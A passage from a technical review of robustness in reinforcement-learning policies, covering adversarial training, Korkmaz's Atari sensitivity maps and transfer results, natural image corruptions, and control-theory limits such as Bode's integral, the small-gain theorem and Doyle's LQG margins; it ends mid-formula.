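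Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, prove a general version of this for contextual bandits, which involve only one step. They assume that environments may change the distribution of observed and hidden variables, but not how these variables and the action produce the reward. Among policies that use only an invariant set of features, they take the one with the highest average reward in the training environments. In every environment, this policy does at least as well as always taking the same action. Under stronger conditions, no policy of any kind has a better worst case.

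Those conditions are demanding. At least one invariant set of features must exist, and every hidden variable must affect the reward directly, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell from the data which of several invariant sets is best. An invariance found in the training environments must also hold in all the others, so the training environments must differ enough to expose the unstable features. For example, nobody could tell from one country's recordings that the lorries were an unreliable guide.

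The most important condition is that the shifts can be severe. For every environment, there must be another in which the observed features have the same distribution but the unstable ones reveal nothing about the hidden variables, as in the second row of the table. If the lorries chose the smoother lane at least 90% of the time in every environment, the policy using them would earn at least 0.8, and ignoring them would discard useful information. If there are no hidden variables, the ordinary approach of pooling all the data and using every feature is already optimal.

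De Haan and colleagues claim that a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible to arbitrary changes in the state. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a more precise version, in which a feature that is merely correlated with the reward can be safe to use if no environment changes that correlation. Their theorem does not cover closed-loop settings, where the policy's actions affect later states, or situations outside the range of the training data, such as the first snowfall.

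### Adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

One might expect adversarial training to remove spurious features, since a common explanation of adversarial attacks is that they exploit such features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that it can do the opposite. Suppose that the answer y always equals x₁, a property of the object, and that x₂, a property of the background, also equals y in the training data. Two rules fit perfectly:

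prediction = x₁

prediction = ½x₁ + ½x₂

An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can move the first rule's prediction by ε but the second rule's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to spread the attack over two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second rule. If the background later flips sign, so that x₂ = −y, the second rule always predicts 0.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, splitting the weight doesn't reduce the worst change, as with the two lane-offset sensors, so using the background offers no advantage. It does offer one if the background feature has a larger scale. If x₂ equals 3y, the rule ⅓x₂ fits perfectly and its output changes by at most ε/3, so adversarial training favours relying on the background alone. Moayeri and colleagues derive the general loss for linear models with normally distributed inputs and find the same dependence on the norm and on scale.

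They then compared 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with standard ones. In one test, they replaced each photograph's background with one from either the same class or a random class, and measured how much lower accuracy was with the random backgrounds. The drop was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten classifiers trained with ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks. For one network, the relative drop rose from 9.7% to 18.9%. In a second test, on land birds and water birds pasted onto the wrong backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 classifiers and six of the ten ℓ∞ ones had a larger accuracy gap than the standard networks.

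Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, but that doesn't explain this. Noise and blur, which leave the link between object and background intact, reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as that of standard networks, while photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions reduced it by a larger proportion. The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training. It comes from classifiers, so policies need their own tests, such as Korkmaz's with Atari games.

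### Changing the hidden cause instead of the pixels

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, studied spurious features in reinforcement learning. In their main example, traffic is heavy by day and light at night because of human activity, a hidden common cause, or *confounder*, that the car doesn't observe. A policy may learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road and fail on the night of a big event, when the road is busy. They define the uncertainty set over the confounder's distribution, so that the worst case includes busy nights but not arbitrary noise in every part of the state. They prove that in some specially constructed tasks, a policy from an ordinary robust Markov decision process has a much lower worst-case return under these shifts than a policy optimized for them, whatever the size of the ordinary process's uncertainty set.

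Their algorithm cannot observe the confounder, so it imitates the effect of changing it. It replaces one part of a recorded state, such as brightness, with the value from another recorded state that differs greatly in that part but little in the rest. A learned model then predicts the next state and reward, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data. The table gives average rewards in four of their eight simulated tasks after the correlation changed, scaled so that 1 is what the standard policy earned before the change.

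| Task | Standard training | Training with random noise | Training with an adversary | Ding and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, brightness and traffic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Driving, crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| Robot arm, lifting | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Training against small perturbations sometimes produced a worse policy than standard training. Ding and colleagues' new method did best in all eight tasks, but they also designed those tasks, using the kind of changes that the method imitates. The method gave no special protection against strong random noise. In the lifting task with noise of 0.1, it scored 0.44 and standard training scored 0.46. It has been tested only on short lists of numbers, not on camera images. Swapping one part of a state can also break a real causal link.

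A later approach changes which situations the policy trains on instead of changing the states. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary selects training levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own. Selecting levels with the lowest return would favour impossible ones, which have no regret because every policy fails on them. In the cheese maze, an agent that always runs to the same corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary usually selects those levels more often than random sampling would. Policies trained with each of the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese even when only 1% of the available levels had it away from the corner. The approach does need some of these levels, because running to the corner has no regret if the cheese is always there.

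## What adversarial training did to both measures in Atari policies

In the 2021 study, Korkmaz compared two kinds of Atari policy that choose actions by their Q-values. One was trained with DDQN (double deep Q-network), a standard algorithm, and the other with SA-DDQN (state-adversarial DDQN), which adds the sensitivity penalty devised by Zhang and colleagues. Korkmaz looked for the smallest change to the image that would alter a policy's action, and also blanked pixels one at a time. Both tests showed that adversarial training had changed the policies, but it is harder to tell whether it improved them on one measure and harmed them on the other.

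### The smallest change that alters an action

Many attacks start with a limit on the perturbation and look for the most harmful one within it. Korkmaz used a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimize ‖s′ − s‖ subject to argmax_a Q(s′, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

Here s is the true image, s′ is the altered one, and argmax_a Q(s, a) is the action with the highest Q-value. This applies the idea of a smallest breaking shift to a single decision instead of a mean cost.

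Korkmaz also limited the change in each pixel to less than 1/255, the limit for which SA-DDQN policies can have certificates. These perturbations still changed the actions of SA-DDQN policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The Freeway result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had certified every action of their own Freeway policy. Korkmaz's Freeway policy can't have had a valid certificate in the states where the attack succeeded. A certificate applies only to the trained network it was computed for, and some versions of SA-DDQN training produce networks with no certificates.

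The next step was to take the *Fourier transform* of each perturbation, which writes an image as a sum of waves. At low frequencies, broad areas of the screen brighten or darken together. At high frequencies, neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions. Korkmaz added up the energy at each frequency f:

E(f) = sum of |F(u, v)|² over all waves with max(u, v) = f

where F(u, v) is the strength of the wave with frequency u in one direction and v in the other. In all three games, the perturbations for SA-DDQN policies were more concentrated at low frequencies than those for standard policies. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

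The shift in frequency alone doesn't show that adversarial training made the policy more sensitive to broad patterns. Suppose a fine pattern of size 1 is enough to change a standard policy's action, while a broad pattern needs size 5. If adversarial training changes those sizes to 10 and 6, the broad pattern becomes the easier attack, but the policy withstands more of both. If it changes them to 10 and 3, the broad pattern is again the easier attack, but the policy has become more sensitive to it. The test also doesn't measure return, so some of the changed actions may not have reduced it.

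### KMAP and HMAP

*KMAP* estimates how much value a policy would lose if one pixel went black. Let Z_ij(s) be the image s with pixel (i, j) set to zero. Then

K(i, j) = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a′)

where a\* is the best action for the true image and a′ is the best action for the image with the blanked pixel. Both Q-values come from the true image. In the lane-keeping example, turning slightly right had a Q-value of 9.6, going straight 9.1 and turning left 6.5. If blanking a pixel makes the policy go straight, K is 0.5, and if it makes the policy turn left, K is 3.1. If the policy still turns right, K is 0, however much the Q-values moved. A computer repeats this for all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image and adds up the scores over the frames of play.

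*HMAP* measures the change in action probabilities instead. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(s, a) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/T)

where the sum runs over all actions b, and T is a constant that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. HMAP is then the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after blanking:

H(i, j) = −Σ π(s, a) log π(Z_ij(s), a)

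With T = 1, the three steering actions have probabilities of 60.5%, 36.7% and 2.7%. A pixel that swaps the Q-values of turning right and going straight scores 0.89, while a pixel with no effect still scores 0.77 because cross-entropy includes the policy's existing uncertainty. KMAP would give these pixels 0.5 and 0.

Korkmaz compares whole maps by dividing the sum of the absolute scores (the ℓ1 norm) by the ℓ2 norm. If k pixels have equal scores and the rest have scores of zero, this ratio is √k, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of pixels. The ratio is highest, at 84, when every pixel has the same score.

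| Game | KMAP ratio, standard | Equivalent pixels | KMAP ratio, SA-DDQN | Equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 2,887 | 20.5 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 1,475 | 4.9 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 1,099 | 11.3 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2,480 | 2.0 | 4 |

Adversarial training therefore concentrated the KMAP scores on far fewer pixels in every game. The HMAP ratios hardly changed, all staying between 83.9 and 84.0. Korkmaz takes this as a sign that KMAP is the better measure. That seems right, but HMAP's formula probably explains much of why its ratios hardly changed. When harmless pixels score nearly as much as harmful ones, the map looks uniform for any policy. Subtracting the score of a harmless pixel would leave 0.12 and 0 in the steering example, and might have revealed differences that HMAP missed.

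Multiplying every score by ten leaves the KMAP ratio unchanged, so the table shows how concentrated the sensitivity was but not how strong it was.

Korkmaz's other summary, the entropy of the softmax of the map, does depend on the size of the scores. For Pong it was 8.8615 with standard training and 8.5658 with SA-DDQN, and the maximum possible is 8.8616. These values imply that no pixel in the standard policy's map stood out from the rest by much more than 1 point, while at least one pixel in the SA-DDQN map reached about 5. Peak sensitivity in Pong therefore seems to have risen. The comparison is rough because each network has its own scale of Q-values and the totals depend on how many frames they include.

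KMAP also uses the policy's own value estimates, not scores measured by continuing the game with the pixel blanked. This matters more for SA-DDQN, because Korkmaz has reported elsewhere that adversarially trained policies estimate the values of non-optimal actions inaccurately. When a blanked pixel changes the action, KMAP subtracts the estimated value of a non-optimal action, so bad estimates could account for part of the difference between the maps.

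### Did the old sensitivities disappear?

The study's main claim about features is that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates new ones. The RoadRunner maps fit this claim. The standard policy was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen that the player can't reach, while the SA-DDQN policy was most sensitive to a single column elsewhere. In Freeway, the standard policy's map was brightest where the action takes place, while the SA-DDQN map was a regular grid. From this, Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerabilities from the features that matter in the game. But in RoadRunner, the standard policy's vulnerabilities were already separate from those features.

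BankHeist is an exception to the main claim. Both maps had a similar pattern near the fuel gauge, only a few pixels apart, and Korkmaz acknowledges that this sensitivity survived adversarial training. It may not be a fault, since the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. Some of the differences between standard and adversarial training could also be due to chance, because there is no comparison of maps from two standard training runs with different random starting weights.

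If the old sensitivities had disappeared, attacks computed from a standard policy should do little harm to an SA-DDQN policy. Korkmaz (2022) tested this as part of a larger experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. The method computes an attack pattern for one random frame and adds it to every frame of another episode. A pattern counts as a *high-sensitivity direction* if it greatly lowers the score but random noise of the same ℓ2 norm doesn't. The *impact* is 0 if the score stays the same and 1 if it falls to what an agent gets by choosing the worst action in every frame.

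Huang and colleagues had found that attacks transfer between policies trained for the same game, and Korkmaz found that they also transfer between games. When the attack favoured changing few pixels, patterns from the same game had impacts of 0.52 to 1.0 across six games, and patterns from a different game had impacts of 0.31 to 0.99. The impact of random noise never exceeded 0.08. Carlini–Wagner patterns from a different game were less reliable, with an impact of 0.97 in Pong but only about 0.02 in BankHeist and TimePilot.

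The fixed pattern sometimes did more harm than a new attack for every frame. In JamesBond, the fixed pattern had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for the separate attacks. The fixed pattern kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the separate attacks led to a different action each time.

Three SA-DDQN policies were tested on patterns computed from standard policies. Patterns from the same game had impacts of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, compared with at most 0.06 for random noise. Patterns from other games had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 in the same three games, respectively. Many of the standard policies' sensitivities therefore remained after adversarial training. KMAP could easily have missed them, because it changes one pixel at a time and these patterns can change many.

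Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of policy share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions". That is too strong, since a pattern can harm two policies without being the most harmful one for either. Random noise is also a weak control because it has no structure. Adding smooth but otherwise random patterns of the same size would show whether only the computed patterns disrupt these networks or any regular pattern does.

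Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The method looks for one direction that summarizes a policy's sensitivity over many frames. For each frame it computes a gradient g, the direction in which a small change most quickly lowers the probability of the policy's chosen action. The *principal direction* G is the vector of length 1 that maximizes the average of (G·g)². Squaring stops gradients that point in opposite directions from cancelling out. In matrix terms, G is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

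L = average of g gᵀ over the frames

For two frames of two pixels each, with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), L has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so G is (1, 0), which changes only the first pixel.

To compare two sets of frames, Korkmaz takes the principal direction G′ of one set and tests it on the other:

Λ = (G′ᵀ L G′) / (Gᵀ L G)

The result is between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, a G′ of (0, 1) gives 1/9, or 0.11. Two unmodified runs of the same policy gave 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. When Korkmaz blurred the images in one run, the values fell to 0.27, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.08. A distribution shift can therefore change which features a policy is most sensitive to without changing the policy. In Pong, however, the direction was already unstable without a shift.

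For SA-DDQN policies, the principal directions were concentrated on small areas of the screen that didn't overlap with those of standard policies. The length of the gradient also varied much more from frame to frame in RoadRunner and Freeway. Korkmaz describes the sensitivities of adversarially trained policies as "disjoint and spikier", but the evidence that they are disjoint is only visual, because the paper reports values of Λ only for runs of the same policy.

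The 2022 and 2024 results are compatible if the principal direction is only one of several sensitive directions. Suppose L is diagonal, with entries 9 and 4 for the standard policy and 4 and 9 for the SA-DDQN policy. The two principal directions have no pixel in common, but each has a Λ of 4/9, or about 0.44, on the other policy, so an attack along either direction would affect both policies. The best reading of the three papers is that adversarial training moved the strongest sensitivities and left many of the others in place.

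### Brightness, blur, rotation and shifting

The perturbations so far came from calculations on a trained network. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used simple image changes that need no knowledge of the policy. One adjusts brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value s with αs + β, and another blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The others are rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts.

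This comparison also included RADIAL, another form of adversarial training. RADIAL calculates upper and lower limits on each Q-value over all permitted perturbations, and penalizes overlap between the range for the chosen action and the ranges for the others. If turning right has a range of 9.2 to 10.0 and going straight 8.7 to 9.5, some perturbation might reverse their order, so the penalty pushes the ranges apart.

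The table gives the impact of each change, where 1 means that the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | BankHeist, standard | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
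| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shifting | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly every policy collapsed under nearly every change, so most of these figures don't show which training method is better. The largest gaps favour adversarial training. Blur in BankHeist ruined the standard policy and hardly affected the SA-DDQN policy. However, Korkmaz reused settings that had caused severe losses in an earlier test on standard policies, so adversarially trained policies had little room to do worse.

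The paper's claim that standard policies are more robust therefore depends on a further test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Adversarially trained policies did worse over a wide range of strengths, most clearly for brightness. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost totally but had a negligible effect on the standard one. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, even an increase of 3.1 is about three times the limit that SA-DDQN trains for, so this result doesn't contradict any certificate. But it does show that a policy protected against tiny changes can be seriously vulnerable to slightly larger ones.

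The brightness and blur results fit the Fourier results fairly well. Uniformly brightening the screen is the lowest-frequency change possible, while blur mostly removes fine detail. A policy that relied on broad patterns instead of fine ones would perform worse under brightening but tolerate blur, as the SA-DDQN policies did. RADIAL is a problem for this explanation, because blur in BankHeist harmed it as much as it harmed the standard policy.

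An independent test gave more mixed results. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied four of Korkmaz's changes to a standard policy and an SA-DQN policy (the same method without the "double"). The table gives the scores. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the standard policy scored 34.1 in Freeway without any change.

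| Change | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, standard | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shifting by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did better under blur in both games, which supports Korkmaz's exception. It did worse under rotation and shifting in Freeway, which supports the general claim. Under brightness and contrast it did much better in Pong, which goes against the clearest result from the sweeps. The table gives only one result for each change, so the ranking could reverse at other strengths. But adversarial training clearly doesn't make policies less robust to every natural change in every game.

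Sun and colleagues also dispute that these changes are imperceptible. They say people can easily see some of the larger ones, such as the 3-degree rotation in Pong. Korkmaz had judged perceptibility with LPIPS, a distance between images that uses a neural network's internal activations to approximate human perception. Whether people can see a change matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it matters less for the safety of a controller, because a knocked camera can cause an accident even if someone notices the tilt.

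### Do these results show the two notions diverging?

The 2021 data show that both measures changed, but not whether the policies became better or worse. The Fourier spectra show that the smallest successful perturbations took a different form, and the KMAP ratios show that sensitivity was concentrated on fewer pixels. The two measures would diverge if an adversarially trained policy lost less return than a standard one under the worst permitted change but was more sensitive to some feature, with each measured on a scale that allows the two policies to be compared.

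The brightness sweep in Korkmaz's 2023 paper comes closest to comparing the two measures. It changed only the scene's brightness, which is a feature in the broad sense. Adversarial training is meant to protect policies against tiny worst-case perturbations, but policies trained this way lost much more score when brightness changed. However, the sweep measured the drop in score rather than the change in the policy's output, so it compares robustness to two kinds of shift. Sun and colleagues' Pong result also makes it doubtful that the effect is general.

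Sun and colleagues recorded both how often an attack changed the policy's action and the final score in the same Freeway runs. The policy was DP-DQN, which cleans up its observations with a *diffusion model* (an image generator that removes noise step by step). Rotating the screen by 1 degree changed 26.9% of the actions and left a score of 27.2. The SHIFT-O attack changed fewer actions, 22.8%, but cut the score to 21.8. A variant, SHIFT-I, changed 51.4% of the actions and cut the score to 10.6. More changed actions usually meant a lower score, but the rotation result shows that a policy can react more often to one change than to another and still lose less from it.

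Another of their results shows that a whole system can become more robust while its policy stays just as sensitive. A defence called DMBP leaves the trained policy unchanged and uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true image from recent frames. With DMBP, the scores in Pong under the four changes were between 14.6 and 20, because most of the disturbance no longer reached the policy.

### The defenders' case and later methods

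Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that robustness need not reduce performance in normal conditions. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack if the adversary can use only perturbed images for which the best action is the same as for the true image. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier three-state example, where no policy was best from every starting state, because the adversary in that example could show states that called for a different action. Li and colleagues argue that such cases are very rare in complex tasks.

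Li and colleagues argue that standard policies are so fragile because ordinary training minimizes the average error in the Q-values, when it should minimize the largest. Suppose one network is wrong by 0.001 on each of 1,000 images, while another is right on 999 of them and wrong by 1 on the last. Both have the same average error, but an attacker can exploit the second network just by finding the one bad image. Their method, CAR-DQN, approximates training on the largest error.

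This is a good reply to the complaint that adversarial training has to reduce ordinary performance. It doesn't address Korkmaz's point about brightness or rotation, because the theorem covers only a chosen set of small perturbations. Li and colleagues themselves cite the 2023 paper's finding that robust agents remain vulnerable to changes outside that set.

Policies can also lose their robustness when attacks slightly exceed the limit used in training. An earlier paper on CAR-DQN, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), tested a version of SA-DQN at three attack strengths. Its Pong score stayed at a perfect 21 at the first strength, but fell to −19.4 at the second and −21 at the third. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) reports that RADIAL also did well in Atari games under small attacks but failed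 under large ones.

The SHIFT attacks go further by changing the game state shown in the image. For example, a diffusion model can generate a plausible Pong frame with the ball in a different place, whereas Korkmaz's changes keep the ball and paddles in the same positions relative to each other. In the main comparison, SHIFT-O attacked every frame, and the best of five defences averaged −14 in Pong. A Pong policy can't become robust by ignoring the ball's position, because it needs that information to play. In Freeway, the standard policy scored 1.2, CAR-DQN 10.2, SA-DQN 19.4 and DMBP 22.0. Robust training still helped in Freeway, although the newer CAR-DQN did worse than SA-DQN.

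Some recent work reduces sensitivity by other means but hasn't repeated Korkmaz's comparison. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that deleting connections from a trained network can only lower an upper bound on the harm from false observations. Its experiments used three simulated robots rather than Atari games. In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* proposed another defence against perturbations within an ε-ball. The paper excludes attacks that change an image's meaning and does not yet include experiments with Atari games, SA-DQN or CAR-DQN.

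## How feedback changes the meaning of sensitivity

Feature sensitivity is a property of the policy alone, but in a closed loop each action changes the next observation, so an error can pass through the policy repeatedly. Making a policy less sensitive can make the closed loop more sensitive, because a policy that reacts weakly to its sensors lets in little error at each step but is slow to correct the deviation that builds up.

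### Three policies for one unstable system

Let x be a deviation from a target, such as the tilt of a balanced stick, and let x′ be its value one step later. Suppose

x′ = 1.2x + u

u = −k(x + e)

where u is the action and e is the sensor error. Without control, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The policy's feature sensitivity is k, because changing its reading by 1 changes its action by k. Substituting the policy into the system gives

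x′ = (1.2 − k)x − ke

Each step keeps a fraction 1.2 − k of the old deviation and adds k times the sensor error.

| Sensitivity k | Fraction kept | Deviation under a constant error b | Standard deviation of x under random noise of standard deviation 1 | Growth coefficient at which stability ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3b | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.29b | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2b | 1.2 | 2.2 |

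With a constant error b, the deviation settles where x′ = x, at a size of kb/(k − 0.2). For the three policies, with k = 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, this is 3b, 1.29b and 1.2b. The least sensitive policy ends with the largest deviation because it removes only a tenth of the deviation per step, so the deviation grows until that tenth equals the 0.3b that the error adds.

No sequence of errors of size at most b causes a larger deviation under these policies than a constant error of size b. With k = 0.3, the current deviation is a sum of past errors with weights 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and so on, which add up to 3. The sum is largest when every error has size b and the same sign. The figures for constant errors are therefore the worst cases over a norm ball of radius b around each observation.

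Independent random errors partly cancel, so their variances add instead of their sizes. If the noise has variance 1 and x has variance v, then v = (1.2 − k)²v + k², so v = k²/(1 − (1.2 − k)²). For k = 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, v is 0.09/0.19 = 0.47, 0.81/0.91 = 0.89 and 1.44. The standard deviations of x are therefore 0.69, 0.94 and 1.2, so the least sensitive policy now does best.

If the growth coefficient drifts upward from 1.2 to a, the fraction of the deviation kept at each step becomes a − k, and the loop is stable only while a is below 1 + k. A constant outside push d, such as a steady wind, leaves a deviation of d/(k − 0.2), which is 10d for k = 0.3, 1.43d for k = 0.9 and 1d for k = 1.2. Low sensitivity is a disadvantage in both cases. Even without drift or an outside push, an initial deviation grows about 95-fold in 25 steps under a policy with no sensitivity, and it also grows under any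 other policy with k below 0.2.

### The sensitivity function and its complement

Control engineers usually describe a loop by its response to disturbances at each frequency ω. In discrete time, they use the complex number z = e^(iω), which stands for moving one step forward. A constant error has z = 1, and an error that changes sign at every step has z = −1. Replacing x′ by zx in the loop equation gives x = −T(z)e, where

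T(z) = k/(z − 1.2 + k)

S(z) = 1 − T(z) = (z − 1.2)/(z − 1.2 + k)

Here S is the *sensitivity function* and T is the *complementary sensitivity function*. In general, a linear system P with controller C has S = 1/(1 + PC) and T = PC/(1 + PC).

T measures how strongly sensor errors affect the controlled system. S measures how strongly the loop's behaviour depends on the system's properties. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) explains that feedback multiplies the effect of a relative error in the system's gain by |S|. With k = 0.3 and a constant error, S is −2, so making the actuator 1% stronger reduces the factor of 3 by about 2%, to 2.94. With k = 0.9, the same change alters the factor of 1.29 by about 0.3%. In control theory, "sensitivity" usually refers to the whole loop, while in papers on neural networks it usually refers to the policy.

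| Sensitivity k | \|T\|, constant error | \|T\|, alternating error | \|S\|, constant | \|S\|, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.69 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 2.20 |

The *H-infinity norm* of T is its largest size at any frequency:

‖T‖∞ = max over ω of |T(e^(iω))|

The maximum of |T| is also the largest possible ratio between the root-sum-square of the deviations and that of the errors, so it is a worst-case gain. In this example the maximum occurs at z = 1, and the norms are 3, 1.29 and 1.2. Independent random noise contains all frequencies equally, so its effect is given by the root-mean-square of |T| instead of the maximum. The policy with k = 0.3 barely responds to fast errors, so it has the smallest root-mean-square even though it has the largest maximum.

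### Limits that no controller can avoid

A *pole* of this system is a factor by which a deviation multiplies at each step without control, and a pole larger than 1 in size makes the system unstable. An unstable *zero* is a rate at which the actions can grow while the measured output stays the same. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, give a lower limit for a system with one unstable pole p and one unstable zero q:

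‖T‖∞ ≥ |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|

The example has a pole at 1.2 and no finite zero. Letting q go to infinity gives a limit of 1.2, which the policy with k = 1.2 attains. An unstable zero at 1.5 would raise the limit to 2.67. Similar limits hold for nonlinear controllers, so replacing the linear rule with a neural network would not avoid them.

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that the worst-case gain in stick balancing has a minimum that the person can't lower by practising. In its model, the minimum is 2.6 for a light stick with an effective length of 1 metre and a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. Shortening the stick to 25 centimetres raises the minimum to about 6.5, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom. Looking halfway up the 1-metre stick instead of at its top introduces an unstable zero and raises the minimum to about 15.

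Xu and colleagues tested whether the same limits affect learned controllers. They hid the upper part of a simulated pole from the camera and trained two kinds of controller, one by reinforcement learning and one by H-infinity control with a model fitted to data. When more of the pole was hidden, both kinds needed more data and had worse final performance. Camera noise did more harm when less of the pole was visible.

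*Bode's integral* limits what a controller can achieve across all frequencies together. In discrete time, for any linear controller that stabilizes the system,

average over ω of ln|S(e^(iω))| = sum of ln|p| over the unstable poles p

In the example, the average of ln |S| is ln 1.2, so the geometric mean of |S| is 1.2 for any choice of k. Increasing k from 0.9 to 1.2 lowers |S| from 0.29 to 0.20 for constant disturbances but raises it from 1.69 to 2.20 for alternating ones. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. For a system that is stable without control, the geometric mean is 1, so a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must still amplify them at others.

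The trade-off is less harmful if the real disturbances are mostly slow, but it is a serious problem if they occur at frequencies the controller amplifies. An engineer therefore needs to know which disturbances to expect before choosing k.

### When errors shrink on every trip round the loop

By the *small-gain theorem*, two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if the product of their worst-case gains is below 1, because a disturbance then shrinks every time it goes around the loop.

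The theorem applies to an error δ in the growth coefficient if we treat δx as an outside push. The loop's worst-case gain from push to deviation is 1/(k − 0.2), which is 10, 1.43 and 1 for the three policies. The theorem therefore guarantees stability if |δ| is below 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0, respectively. Adding these to 1.2 gives the earlier limits of 1.3, 1.9 and 2.2. The guarantee also covers a δ that changes at every step, but it is conservative for decreases. With k = 0.3, the coefficient could fall by 1.9 before the loop became unstable, but the theorem guarantees stability only for falls of less than 0.1.

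Learned perception can create a second loop of this kind, because a camera system often makes larger errors in positions far from its training data. Suppose its error is at most 0.4|x| + b. With k = 0.3, the product of the gains is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With k = 0.9, the product is 1.29 × 0.4 = 0.51, and a system that starts on target stays within about 2.6b of it. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) uses this approach. Accurate perception keeps the system near its training data, where perception remains accurate.

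The theorem also shows when low policy sensitivity is enough to guarantee stability. If the system were x′ = 0.8x + u, its worst-case gain would be 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and any memoryless policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.2 would keep the loop stable, even if its actions pushed in the wrong direction. When the coefficient is 1.2, a policy that outputs zero at the target and has a Lipschitz constant below 0.2 cannot stabilize the system. Low sensitivity can therefore guarantee stability or prevent it, depending on whether the system is stable without control.

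### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The best-known warning about optimal control concerns *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control, which minimizes an expected quadratic cost in a linear system with Gaussian noise. An LQG controller estimates the system's state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. If the controller could measure the whole state exactly, it would remain stable even if the actuator lost almost half its strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin, however small, is guaranteed when the controller relies on the filter.

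Doyle proves this with a system that has two state variables, one actuator and one noisy sensor. If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

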